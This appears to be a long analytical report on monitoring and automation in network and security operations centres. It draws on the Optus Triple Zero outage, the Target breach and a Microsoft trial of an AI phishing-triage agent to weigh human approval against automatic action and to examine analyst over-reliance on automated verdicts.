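Schott found it astounding that staff could overlook alerts for this reason. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a blog post by a software engineer, argues that operational signals are often ambiguous and that the review doesn't examine why the decision made sense to the people involved. The objection seems fair. It would help to know, for example, how many harmless alerts the earlier upgrades had caused. If every upgrade set off the same alerts, the engineers had some reason to expect them, and telling the engineers to take more care would not fix the problem.

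Optus also had trouble counting the failed calls. At about 2:20 pm, it texted Telstra that around ten calls were affected, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Half an hour later, it gave the government a similar figure, according to Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. The true number was more than 40 times higher. The failed calls had never reached the core emergency systems, and extracting the records from deeper in the network took about 12 hours.

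In July 2026 the communications regulator took Optus to court. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of two obligations to connect emergency calls, each with a maximum penalty of 250,000 Australian dollars.

### Why the national total looked normal

Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total. In its draft statement, the company said that national call volumes "did not raise any red flags". Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls from every network, told a parliamentary inquiry that it receives an average of 32,000 emergency calls a day and that the change on 18 September was within the normal range.

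If calls arrived evenly through the day, Telstra would have expected about 18,700 in 14 hours. The 455 failed calls are 2.4% of that. Of the 605 calls from affected customers, 75% failed.

A different national threshold would hardly have helped. To catch a fall of 2.4%, Telstra would have needed a threshold well inside the usual daily variation, which would have raised false alarms constantly. A monitor on each state or gateway could have used a very loose threshold and still caught the failure. The level at which a team aggregates its data can therefore matter as much as the threshold it sets.

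A failure rate that combined ordinary and emergency calls would have looked normal even within South Australia, because ordinary calls recovered quickly and greatly outnumber emergency calls.

Dividing the data has a drawback, because small groups have small counts that can fall to zero by chance. Optus now tests emergency calls by statistical area, and Australia has roughly 340 of these areas. If 32,000 calls a day were spread evenly over them, each would average about four calls an hour, and chance alone would leave six or seven areas without a call in any given hour. A single company's calls would be sparser still, so an alert for every silent area would be useless.

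Test calls avoid this problem because nearly all of them should succeed, so even one failure is informative. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026) reports that Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, told a Senate hearing that the company makes about 2,000 test calls a day across these areas. If a fifth of them were in the affected states, that would be about 17 an hour, enough to reveal a similar outage within minutes. A fault confined to one area could go undetected for longer, because each area would get only about six tests a day.

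The two software vendors give different advice on this. Dynatrace recommends alerting on totals instead of on individual components or versions. Its example is an app whose errors are counted separately for each version. Every release then adds another source of alerts, and many of the alerts share one cause. Dynatrace expects a spike in the total to be noticeable, and leaves finding the faulty version for later. That works if the faulty version has many users, but the total may barely move if only 1% of users have it.

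New Relic can calculate a separate baseline for each of up to 20,000 signals, so that normal behaviour in one can't mask a failure in another. But operators must use one sensitivity setting for all of them. The software also can't train these baselines on stored data, so they will be unreliable at first.

Operators can combine the two approaches by detecting faults in small groups of data and sending notices for large ones. It makes sense to divide the data only by things that can fail separately, such as a gateway, a region or a type of call. If one gateway sets off alerts in 60 areas, the tool can merge them into a single notice. The same applies in a SOC, where a burst of failed logins on one server may go unnoticed in the company-wide total.

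### Changing a setting safely

Operators should test a new setting before it can send notifications or take action. Dynatrace suggests spending two to four weeks recording the events a new rule would have raised, without notifying anyone, and then checking how often it fired. New Relic lets operators plot past deviations against a candidate threshold. Operators can test AI verdicts in a similar way by recording what the tool would have closed or isolated while analysts decide without seeing its answer.

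Dynatrace also recommends starting with a loose threshold and tightening it gradually, because a team that has learned to ignore an alert takes a long time to trust it again. This is sensible for most performance measurements. For an emergency service, operators should keep the existing alert during the trial, since a loose threshold might miss the only failure that year.

A quiet month can reveal false alarms but not missed incidents, so the team should also replay old incidents through the new setting. Optus's whole network went down in November 2023, and a monitor of national call volumes would probably have passed a test based on that outage, but it would have failed one in which calls stopped in a single state. Replays should therefore include altered versions of past incidents, with the same fault in a smaller area, at a slower pace or in only one service.

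Once the team has chosen a setting, it should record who owns it, the reason for it, and what it is likely to miss. Another Optus setting, a timer, shows why the reason matters. It controls how long a phone keeps trying to place an emergency call before it looks for an alternative. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because the regulator was concerned about one model of Google phone, which couldn't reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call. A software update later fixed the phone, but the timer stayed at 10 seconds. Other Australian carriers use 150 to 600. During the outage, the short timer appears to have made phones less likely to reach another network, and Optus has since restored the old value. If the record had tied the setting to that phone's software, the setting's owner would have had a reason to review it after the update.

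The next step is to release the setting in stages. A SOC might begin with one office or one type of alert, let the tool close alerts there, and allow it to isolate machines only after that has gone well. The stages have to be similar. Optus and Nokia had successfully upgraded 15 firewalls before the upgrade that caused the outage, but that upgrade used a different procedure, so the earlier successes were weak evidence that it was safe. Someone also has to review the results of each stage before the next begins.

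Operators need to recheck settings after any change to the network or to the model behind a tool. A team can keep a fixed set of old alerts with known outcomes and rerun it after every update to see whether the same setting now gives different results. Dynatrace also recommends a regular review, for example every quarter, of alerts that fire often without anyone acting on them and alerts that have been silent for months. An alert may be silent because the service is healthy or because the alert no longer works, and the team can only find out which by testing it.

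As a guide for these reviews, Dynatrace proposes that a healthy service should be in an alert state no more than 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. The figure is useful for finding noisy rules, but operators shouldn't treat it as a quota, because a correct alert about a 14-hour outage would use up about 19 months of that allowance.

Finally, the team needs to keep the old setting and decide in advance who may restore it and on what evidence. Optus took more than 13 hours to realise that it should reverse its change, although the reversal itself took only minutes. A rule to unlock the gateway if call failures rose in the first half hour, and to look for the cause afterwards, would have shortened the outage far more than a faster repair. Restoring an old setting also does not reopen alerts that the tool has already closed, so a SOC should keep those alerts and examine them again.

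## When should a person approve an action before the system takes it?

Prior approval makes sense when a mistaken action would do more harm than a delay, and when the person approving it is likely to notice the mistake. Both conditions vary by action, so one rule for everything a tool can do will rarely work.

### The case for asking first

The most direct evidence for prior approval comes from the university SOC, where analysts overruled the agent in eight of the 30 cases it judged malicious. If the agent had isolated a machine in each case, more than a quarter of the isolations would have gone against the analysts' judgement, though nobody checked who was right. Several would probably have achieved nothing, because the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

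Approval also makes a named person answerable for the action, which matters to anyone who loses service because of it. This argument weakens as approvals become more frequent, because an analyst who approves an isolation every two minutes can't have examined each one. Approval can fail even with several reviewers. At Optus, three reviewers approved a plan that left out the traffic diversion.

A stronger reason for caution is that software repeats its mistakes. A faulty rule can isolate every matching machine within minutes, whereas an analyst who wrongly isolates a server may hear about it before isolating another. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, described such a case in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025).

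On 20 October 2025, Amazon was recovering from a large outage and bringing new servers into service. Its load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many servers, run health checks and stop sending traffic to any server that fails. Some healthy servers failed the checks because their network settings hadn't reached them yet. The system removed them, put them back when the next check succeeded, and removed them again. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more working capacity out of service. Customers had connection errors for hours. Healthy capacity returned after engineers switched off the automatic failover.

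At Amazon's scale, nobody could have approved every removal of capacity. Amazon responded by limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. A security operations center could cap automatic isolations at, say, three an hour and require approval for the fourth. A person should then find out whether a serious attack or a faulty rule caused the sudden run of isolations.

### The case for acting first

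An attacker who has entered one machine usually tries to reach others, and the time this takes is called the breakout time. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, as cited by Prophet Security, put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. Prophet's survey of 250 IT and security professionals found that an average investigation takes about 75 minutes, according to IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026). On those averages, an investigation that began at the moment of entry would finish about 46 minutes after the attacker had reached another machine.

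The comparison somewhat overstates the need for automatic action. Both companies sell faster response, and an analyst can approve isolating a laptop before finishing an investigation. At the university SOC, analysts closed half their tickets within 11.5 minutes. But no approval process can keep up with a 27-second breakout, and even 29 minutes is short if the alert arrives at night or waits in a queue.

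ITPro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* describes a survey by ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring tools. In the survey, 49% of organisations recognised ransomware only when the attackers were already copying data out, or later, up from less than a third in 2025. This shows how damaging delay can be, but it is weaker evidence against requiring approval before a response, because an automatic response can't begin before the alert either.

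Many alerts are never investigated, so nobody gets the chance to approve a response. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a survey by Dropzone AI, a vendor of AI investigation tools, in which organisations never investigated 55% of alerts and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. Of Prophet's respondents, 40% had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because they lacked the staff to investigate the results. According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts also write blanket suppression rules and skim alerts by severity. Requiring approval for an action therefore amounts to deciding not to act when nobody opens the alert.

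A backlog of unread alerts is a better reason to automate investigation than to have a tool isolate a machine for every alert, since most of the unread alerts are false. Automatic investigation could discard the harmless alerts and pass the rest to a person.

### When more review lowers detection

Reviewers also dismiss real attacks. In the mathematical model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, they dismiss so many that full review catches fewer attacks than almost no review.

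The model has three detectors, one each for the network, individual machines and industrial equipment, and any of them can raise an alert. Together they flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a share *p* of the alerts, chosen at random. They confirm 90% of the attacks they see and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. The system acts automatically on every alert that nobody reviews. This gives

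detection = 0.984 × (0.90*p* + (1 − *p*))

false alarms acted on = 0.143 × (0.05*p* + (1 − *p*))

where the second line is the probability that a harmless event leads to an action.

The first two columns of results below come from the paper. The last column uses the same numbers but assumes that the system takes no action on an alert until someone reviews it.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Detection, if unreviewed alerts trigger action | False alarms acted on | Detection, if unreviewed alerts wait |
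|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 | 0.221 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 | 0.885 |

Full review therefore lowers detection by about nine percentage points and prevents nearly all the wrongful actions. If 2% of events are attacks, as in the model, going from 12% review to full review lets through 17 more attacks per 10,000 events and prevents about 1,170 wrongful actions, or 68 for each extra missed attack. Before counting the analysts' time, full review is cheaper unless a missed attack costs more than 68 times as much as a wrongful action. The ratio was 49 in the earlier file-server example, so full review would be cheaper there, even when each review costs 50.

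Full review lowers detection because the model assumes that reviewers catch 90% of attacks. This multiplies detection by 0.9, however good the detectors are. If reviewers caught 99%, detection would fall only to 0.974.

Choosing alerts for review at random makes the trade-off between detection and false alarms worse than necessary. Suppose 80% of the flagged attacks and 5% of the false alarms have very high scores (invented shares). If the system acts on those at once and people review everything else, detection is 0.964 and the false-alarm figure is 0.014. This achieves most of full review's reduction in false alarms for a fifth of the loss in detection. Reviewing the highest-priority alerts first would probably backfire in a system that acts on every unreviewed alert, although the paper predicts an improvement. With the same invented shares, reviewing only the high scores would lower detection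 to 0.905 and leave the false-alarm figure at 0.136, because analysts would spend their time on real attacks while the system acted on the doubtful alerts.

The model also assumes that automatic action always works. In practice a machine may be offline, or the tool may lack permission to isolate it. If automatic isolation succeeded 85% of the time and an analyst's own response always did, detection would be 0.836 with no review and 0.885 with full review. (If the analyst's approval merely starts the same tool, both routes fail equally often and review loses this advantage.)

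Whether review helps or hurts detection depends mainly on what the system does with unreviewed alerts. The last column of the table matters most for a centre that is short of staff. When unreviewed alerts wait for review, every additional review raises detection, and a team that can review only 12% of its alerts stops about one attack in ten.

The paper concludes that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all, but its two equations don't show this. Both are linear in *p*, so if each kind of error has a fixed weight, the weighted total is lowest at one end of the range of *p*. An intermediate amount of review could be best if analysts became less accurate as their workload grew, but the paper leaves that for future work. It also has no field data, and its detection rates are illustrative.

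### Comparing actions

Adding a note to an alert is very different from reconfiguring a core router, but the model treats all actions alike. The table compares six actions. Its entries are judgements about a typical organisation, and local facts could change any of them.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who suffers from a mistake? | Cost of waiting | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add context to an alert | Yes, completely | One analyst, briefly | Analyst time | Automatic |
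| Close an alert | Yes, if someone notices the mistake | Nobody at first, many people if the attack was real | Low | Automatic for alert types with a good record, plus random checks |
| Block an outside address | Yes, in minutes | Anyone who uses a service at that address | High during an attack | Automatic, with an expiry time and a list of protected addresses |
| Isolate a server | Yes, but lost work stays lost | Everyone who depends on the server | High if an attacker is active | Automatic for minor machines, approval for important ones |
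| Reroute traffic | Usually, in minutes | One region, or several if the new route overloads | Failed calls every minute | Automatic up to a tested capacity limit |
| Change a core router | Sometimes only by going to the site | Possibly the whole network | Usually low, since most changes are planned | Approval, with a tested way back |

Wrongly closing an alert is the hardest mistake to discover because it disturbs nobody, which is also why closing an alert seems like the safest action after adding context. Nobody will call to report the mistake, as a payroll clerk would within minutes of losing access to a server. Closures therefore need random checks more than they need prior approval.

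Blocking an IP address is easy to reverse but can affect people who have nothing to do with the attack. Many companies share the large cloud providers' addresses, so a block aimed at one attacker may also cut off a supplier's website. Setting the block to expire limits the harm if nobody remembers to remove it.

The ability to undo an action, such as a change to a core router, is worth testing before anyone relies on it. In *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), Janardhan explains how engineers at Facebook issued a maintenance command that unintentionally disconnected the company's data centres from one another. An automatic check should have stopped the command but had a bug. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, then withdrew from the internet, as they were designed to do when they couldn't reach a data centre. The engineers' usual remote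 access had failed along with the network, so they had to send people to the data centres. A second person's approval might not have helped much if they also believed the command was safe. A way into the routers that didn't depend on the network would have shortened the outage.

When an action is easy to reverse, the system can take it before a person approves it. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that some protective actions can begin before an investigation ends, such as stopping a suspicious process from reaching other systems or preventing a user from opening more sessions. If disconnecting a healthy server during a half-hour investigation costs 100, and leaving an attacker connected for that time costs 5,000 (these figures are again invented), the cost rule gives a threshold of 100 / 5,100, or about 2%. The system could then disconnect the server even when an attack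 is fairly unlikely, and a person could decide whether to extend the disconnection.

Bugal would still let a person review, interrupt or redirect any response that could disrupt users or essential systems. The two positions are compatible if the system can reliably reconnect the server and the organisation can tolerate half an hour without it. The organisation probably can't go that long without a server that handles emergency calls.

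### Levels of automation

Approving each action and letting the system act are two points on a longer scale. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to anyone. Human in the loop corresponds to level 5, and human on the loop roughly to levels 6 and 7.

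Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical on a screen, since both show a proposed action and a button. If nobody responds, the server stays connected at level 5, but at level 6 the system isolates it when the time runs out. A centre with nobody on duty at 3 am has to choose between these outcomes, and may prefer level 5 for the payroll server and level 6 for a receptionist's laptop.

The three researchers also separate four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The university SOC's agent gathered and analysed information by itself, chose actions at level 4 and carried out none of them. The researchers advise judging a design first by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

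Telecom companies use a shorter scale from TM Forum, an association of network operators and their suppliers. It runs from level 0, where people do everything by hand, to level 5, where the system is fully autonomous. The level depends on whether people or software carry out changes, monitor the network, analyse problems, make decisions and set the goals. At level 2, software carries out changes that people decide on. At level 3, people and software share the decisions. At level 4, software makes the decisions, though people still help set its goals.

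It helps to state the level separately for each action, as in the table above, because approval requirements can vary within a network. An operator might let software switch off idle radio equipment at night without asking anyone (level 4) but require an engineer to decide on every change to a core router (level 2).

### What security teams allow in practice

Late in 2026, Strike48 published a survey of 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US, at organisations with at least 200 employees. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 30% let AI agents act with high or full autonomy, 23% let them act within defined boundaries, and 47% have people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. Strike48 sells such agents, so it benefits if readers believe that autonomy is normal and that better products can solve distrust of it.

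The survey also found that 74% of respondents had deployed agents in their SOC, compared with a May figure of 36% from Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), which surveyed only 100 leaders. Sampling error alone can't explain the 38-point rise, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the May figure counted agents running in production for a single use case. In the May survey, 84% agreed that agents should handle basic triage, while 22% were ready to fully automate even the simplest triage tasks.

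Darktrace, which also sells AI security tools, reports less autonomy than Strike48 does. In Darktrace's survey, 14% of security professionals let AI take some actions independently, 70% required human approval and 13% allowed only recommendations. Unlike Strike48's survey, Darktrace's had no option for AI acting within boundaries, so some respondents who would have chosen that option may have chosen human approval instead.

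The answers also depend on who is surveyed. According to Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, 18% of executives believed their AI had high autonomy, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Strike48's 30% may be too high for the same reason, since it surveyed leaders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* reports that a third survey, by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint, found only 25% of security teams actively using agents for defence. One respondent said an agent that's "confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". The surveys' results vary too much to settle on a percentage, but in the two that covered autonomy, most teams limited what AI could do alone.

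Strike48's respondents also said what would lead them to trust an agent to act:

| Requirement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Proven accuracy in their own environment over time | 57% |
| A full record of every action and the data behind it | 53% |
| Technical limits the agent can't exceed | 46% |
| A precisely defined scope for each agent | 44% |
| A reliable way to undo any action | 40% |

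Technical limits are worth more than their third place suggests, because an account without permission to isolate servers can't do so whatever the language model writes. A prompt instruction not to isolate servers works only if the model follows it.

Vendors commonly recommend that people approve a tool's actions until it has built a record of accuracy. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an opinion piece on behalf of the vendor Exaforce, describes teams that begin by approving each recommendation and gradually let the tool act without approval on the alert types where it has done well. Bugal considers it especially important to review an autonomous system's decisions during the first 90 to 180 days.

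Whether that is long enough depends on how often the tool acts. As with closed alerts, it takes about 300 checks without a mistake to show that errors are rarer than about 1%. A tool that recommends ten isolations a week needs 30 weeks to reach that number, slightly longer than Bugal's upper figure. A tool that recommends one router change a month would need 25 years. An operator therefore can't use a track record to justify automating rare, serious actions, and has to rely on rehearsals, hard limits and a way to undo the action. Even for common actions, the record is reliable only if the analysts examined the evidence before approving.

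### What the rules require

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

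Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it (with exceptions for law enforcement and border control). Other high-risk systems could probably comply with a human on the loop, provided the person can intervene in time.

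Most network monitoring seems to fall outside the article. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat an AI system in critical infrastructure as high-risk only if it is a safety component and its user is an organisation that a member state has formally designated as critical. Public telecom networks, cloud services and data centres count as critical digital infrastructure, but a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity to prevent injury or damage to property. The draft gives a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as an example. It excludes tools that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load, as well as systems used only for cybersecurity, a category that would include most SOC tools.

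On that reading, software that automatically reroutes telephone traffic would probably not be high-risk either, because it protects the service rather than the equipment. The Optus outage shows that a loss of service can endanger lives even when nothing is damaged.

The boundary of the high-risk category is not entirely clear. One system the draft lists as high-risk detects anomalies in electricity-grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. But the European Commission's page of examples describes a tool that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, and concludes that it lacks a direct safety function. A company whose tool falls between these two descriptions would need legal advice. Separately, some telecom equipment could become high-risk because the draft includes radio equipment among the regulated products whose embedded AI may qualify.

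The requirements don't apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. A high-risk system in use before the relevant start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

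Official advice is stricter for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety, to build in ways to run the equipment if the AI fails, and not to let language models make safety decisions. The advice isn't binding and is meant for industrial plants rather than office or telephone networks. It applies most directly to a SOC that also protects a plant, where isolating a suspicious computer might stop the pump it controls.

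## Do analysts trust automated alerts too much?

Human review protects an organisation only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the tool. Analysts sometimes trust automation too much and sometimes too little, and which they do seems to depend on the tool's verdict. In a randomised trial at Microsoft, professional analysts missed far more attacks when an AI agent had wrongly called them harmless, but a false "malicious" verdict had no clear effect. However, the best-known failures in real organisations involve correct alarms that nobody acted on.

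### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, warn that analysts may rely on automation so heavily that they stop looking for information that would confirm or contradict it. This automation bias can cause two errors. An analyst may act on a wrong alert, for example by isolating a healthy server that the tool flagged as compromised, or may miss an attack because the tool raised no alert or returned a verdict of "benign". An organisation's own records probably understate how often the second error occurs, because nobody complains about a missed attack.

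Under-reliance means ignoring or discounting correct output. Analysts can expect an alert to be false without under-relying on it, and when attacks are rare, that is usually a good guess. The mistake is to dismiss an alert that was worth checking. After 100 false alerts from one rule, the next may still be worth reviewing because a missed attack can do so much damage, but few people would give it the attention they gave the first.

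The results from the university SOC showed that researchers can't use agreement rates to tell good judgement from deference. For that, they need cases in which they know the tool is wrong.

Both errors can occur in a NOC too. An engineer might replace a healthy switch because the tool flagged it as faulty, or overlook an outage because every indicator was green. The experiments described here all concern security, so their figures may not apply to fault management.

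### Workload, early impressions and false alarms

A heavy workload encourages analysts to accept or dismiss alerts without checking them. Fuchs calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each. TechSpective's *Your SOC is investigating less than half its alerts every day* (2026) reports that the average organisation in the Ponemon survey that Crogl commissioned had only seven people to manage its alerts. They each investigated about 230 alerts a day, which allows two minutes per alert in an eight-hour shift. In that time an analyst can read a verdict but can seldom repeat the searches behind it, so the decision depends largely on what the analyst already expects from the tool.

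Early experience with a tool may shape how much analysts trust it. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people triage alerts in a simulated security operations centre, using an AI tool that sometimes gave misleading recommendations. Some participants gradually stopped checking the recommendations. They decided faster, overrode the tool less often and described their decisions as "obvious". Participants who saw misleading recommendations early tended to keep verifying by hand and overriding the tool, even after it became more accurate. Serious failures changed people's trust more than gradual improvement did.

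Participants also accepted assertively worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones, including some participants who had been sceptical until then. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) cites earlier research in which people also accepted a language model's suggestions more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not the suggestions were correct. That is risky because an LLM's stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, as AIDA's conflicting verdicts showed.

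The evidence from Malamas and Koutras is thin. They give neither the number of participants nor any statistical test, and not all the participants were SOC analysts. They also say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some people could have seen errors early. If the pattern is real, analysts may underuse a tool for a long time after it makes a conspicuous mistake in its first week, and they may fail to scrutinize one that starts well by luck.

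Repeated false alarms tend to make analysts distrust automated alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues cite research showing that too many alarms, in any kind of system, make people less sensitive to them and slower to respond. In their survey of 20 practitioners, 11 agreed that they sometimes relied on experience and intuition instead of monitoring alerts, and 2 disagreed. Fourteen thought that human analysts could find anomalies that automated systems had missed. The survey was small and came before LLM agents, but its respondents were already inclined to doubt their tools.

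### When real attacks are rare

People miss a larger share of signals when those signals are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested it with a simulated clerical job in which each participant handled 300 emails, some containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, or about 3, 15 or 60 per participant.

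Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, which would mean that each halving of the rate reduces accuracy by about the same amount. As automation removes more attacks, the human operator becomes more likely to miss those that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". They also consider how someone could deliberately exploit this effect by making attacks rare so that the operator is easier to fool.

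Better filters can still make an organisation safer despite the paradox. In an example with invented miss rates, 500 of 10,000 emails are attacks and staff miss 20% of them, so 100 succeed. A filter then removes 400 attacks, leaving 100 among 9,600 emails, or about 1%. Even if staff now miss half of those, only 50 succeed. But a manager who assumed that staff would still miss only 20% would have expected 20 successful attacks. The filter and staff review are not independent layers of protection, because the filter changes how well staff detect attacks.

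The effect may be weaker in a SOC, because analysts triaging alerts are looking for attacks, while clerical workers read email as part of other work. But real attacks make up far less than 1% of the alerts in many SOC queues.

### The alarm that Target ignored

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment-card numbers from Target, a US retail chain, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives the reported sequence of events:

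| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network, reportedly with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor |
| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious activity on a server |
| 30 November | Attackers install software to carry the card data out, and Target's FireEye detection system raises its first urgent alerts about the same server |
| 2 to 3 December | Attackers update the software, FireEye raises more alerts, and data starts to leave the network |
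| 12 December | The US Department of Justice tells Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware |

Based on these dates, Target might have prevented any card data from leaving its network if it had acted within about two days of the first FireEye alerts.

The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which did not indicate that card data was at risk. The committee's staff thought Target's team might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently. They could only speculate, because they worked from press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its forensic investigation. At another retailer, Neiman Marcus, intruders set off almost 60,000 alarms, which its staff took for false positives, according to *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014).

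Distrust may not fully explain what happened at Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a SOC in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to a second SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The Bangalore team evidently thought the alarm deserved attention, so the handover may have failed, or Minneapolis may have had information that is missing from the public accounts.

The Symantec detection makes the dismissal harder to defend, because an analyst who saw both detections together would have had good reason to examine the server, even if most FireEye alerts were false.

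FireEye's system could also delete malware automatically, but Target's team had not allowed it to. According to Dissent, two security experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned this function off because it wrongly flagged harmless data and could halt email and web traffic. Target's choice was therefore common, and reasonable if someone read the alerts promptly. Without automatic deletion, the alerts offered no protection until a person responded.

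Cases like this are a biased sample. The thousands of false alarms that analysts correctly dismiss don't prompt Senate reports, and when a tool classifies an attack as harmless, there is no ignored alarm for journalists to find. Optus engineers attributed real alerts to planned work, which shows that NOC staff can make the same mistake, but neither case shows how often it happens.

### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

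*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured what happens when an AI verdict is wrong. The agent is part of Microsoft's Security Copilot and judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent.

He recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company and had each triage 25 emails. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which expert graders judged 11 malicious. He assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

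- The control group (52 people) worked without AI and saw the emails in random order.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them and saw no verdicts.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to introduce the mistakes himself. He reversed the verdict on ten malicious and five harmless emails, and replaced each explanation with one that suited the false verdict. For example, he gave a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He checked that nothing in the new explanation obviously contradicted the email.

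Each analyst's queue contained one attack that the agent had wrongly judged "not malicious", one harmless email that it had wrongly judged "malicious", and 23 emails that it had judged correctly. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones were right, which matched the queue. He paid analysts more for speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email.

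The table shows how often each group misjudged the emails:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Errors, aware group | Errors, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (correct) | 12% | 18% |
| Attack | Not malicious (false) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (correct) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (false) | 54% | 48% |

Analysts raised far fewer false alarms when a benign verdict was correct, but missed more than twice as many attacks when it was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant. Malicious verdicts, whether correct or wrong, made no statistically significant difference.

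Bono's trial was too small to establish his conclusion that analysts don't "rubber stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts. Each person judged only one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict, so the comparison uses just 56 decisions in one group and 52 in the other. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a 13-point reduction in errors to a 25-point increase. Bono also argues from the time analysts spent on each email, but that argument is hard to check because his published table gives times in inconsistent units.

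For the false benign verdicts, the same calculation gives an increase of between 12 and 46 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the verdict may not account for the whole increase. In the aware group, the mislabelled attack always came after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones, while the control group met its attacks throughout the queue. Some of the extra misses could therefore come from tiredness or the prevalence effect. The blind group had the same order as the aware group but no verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate these causes, but Bono doesn't report it.

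Deferring to the benign verdicts was also quite sensible under the trial's scoring. The average analyst in the aware group correctly judged about four more of the 19 correctly labelled harmless emails than the average analyst in the control group, which earned four points. The extra misses on the mislabelled attack lost about 1.2 points. Deference would have lost more points than it gained only if an attack had been worth more than about 14 harmless emails. An attack probably is worth more than that in most SOCs, so an analyst who behaved the same way at work would be relying on the agent too much.

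### The productivity result

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group and had a 77% higher F1 score. These figures assume that the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts read only the rest, which is how the product normally works. In the trial, the aware group read all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the figures for the shorter procedure afterwards.

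He attributes 83% of the gain to analysts having fewer emails to read and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. About one in eight reported emails was an attack, so an analyst who read only the emails flagged by a perfect agent would find an attack in every one.

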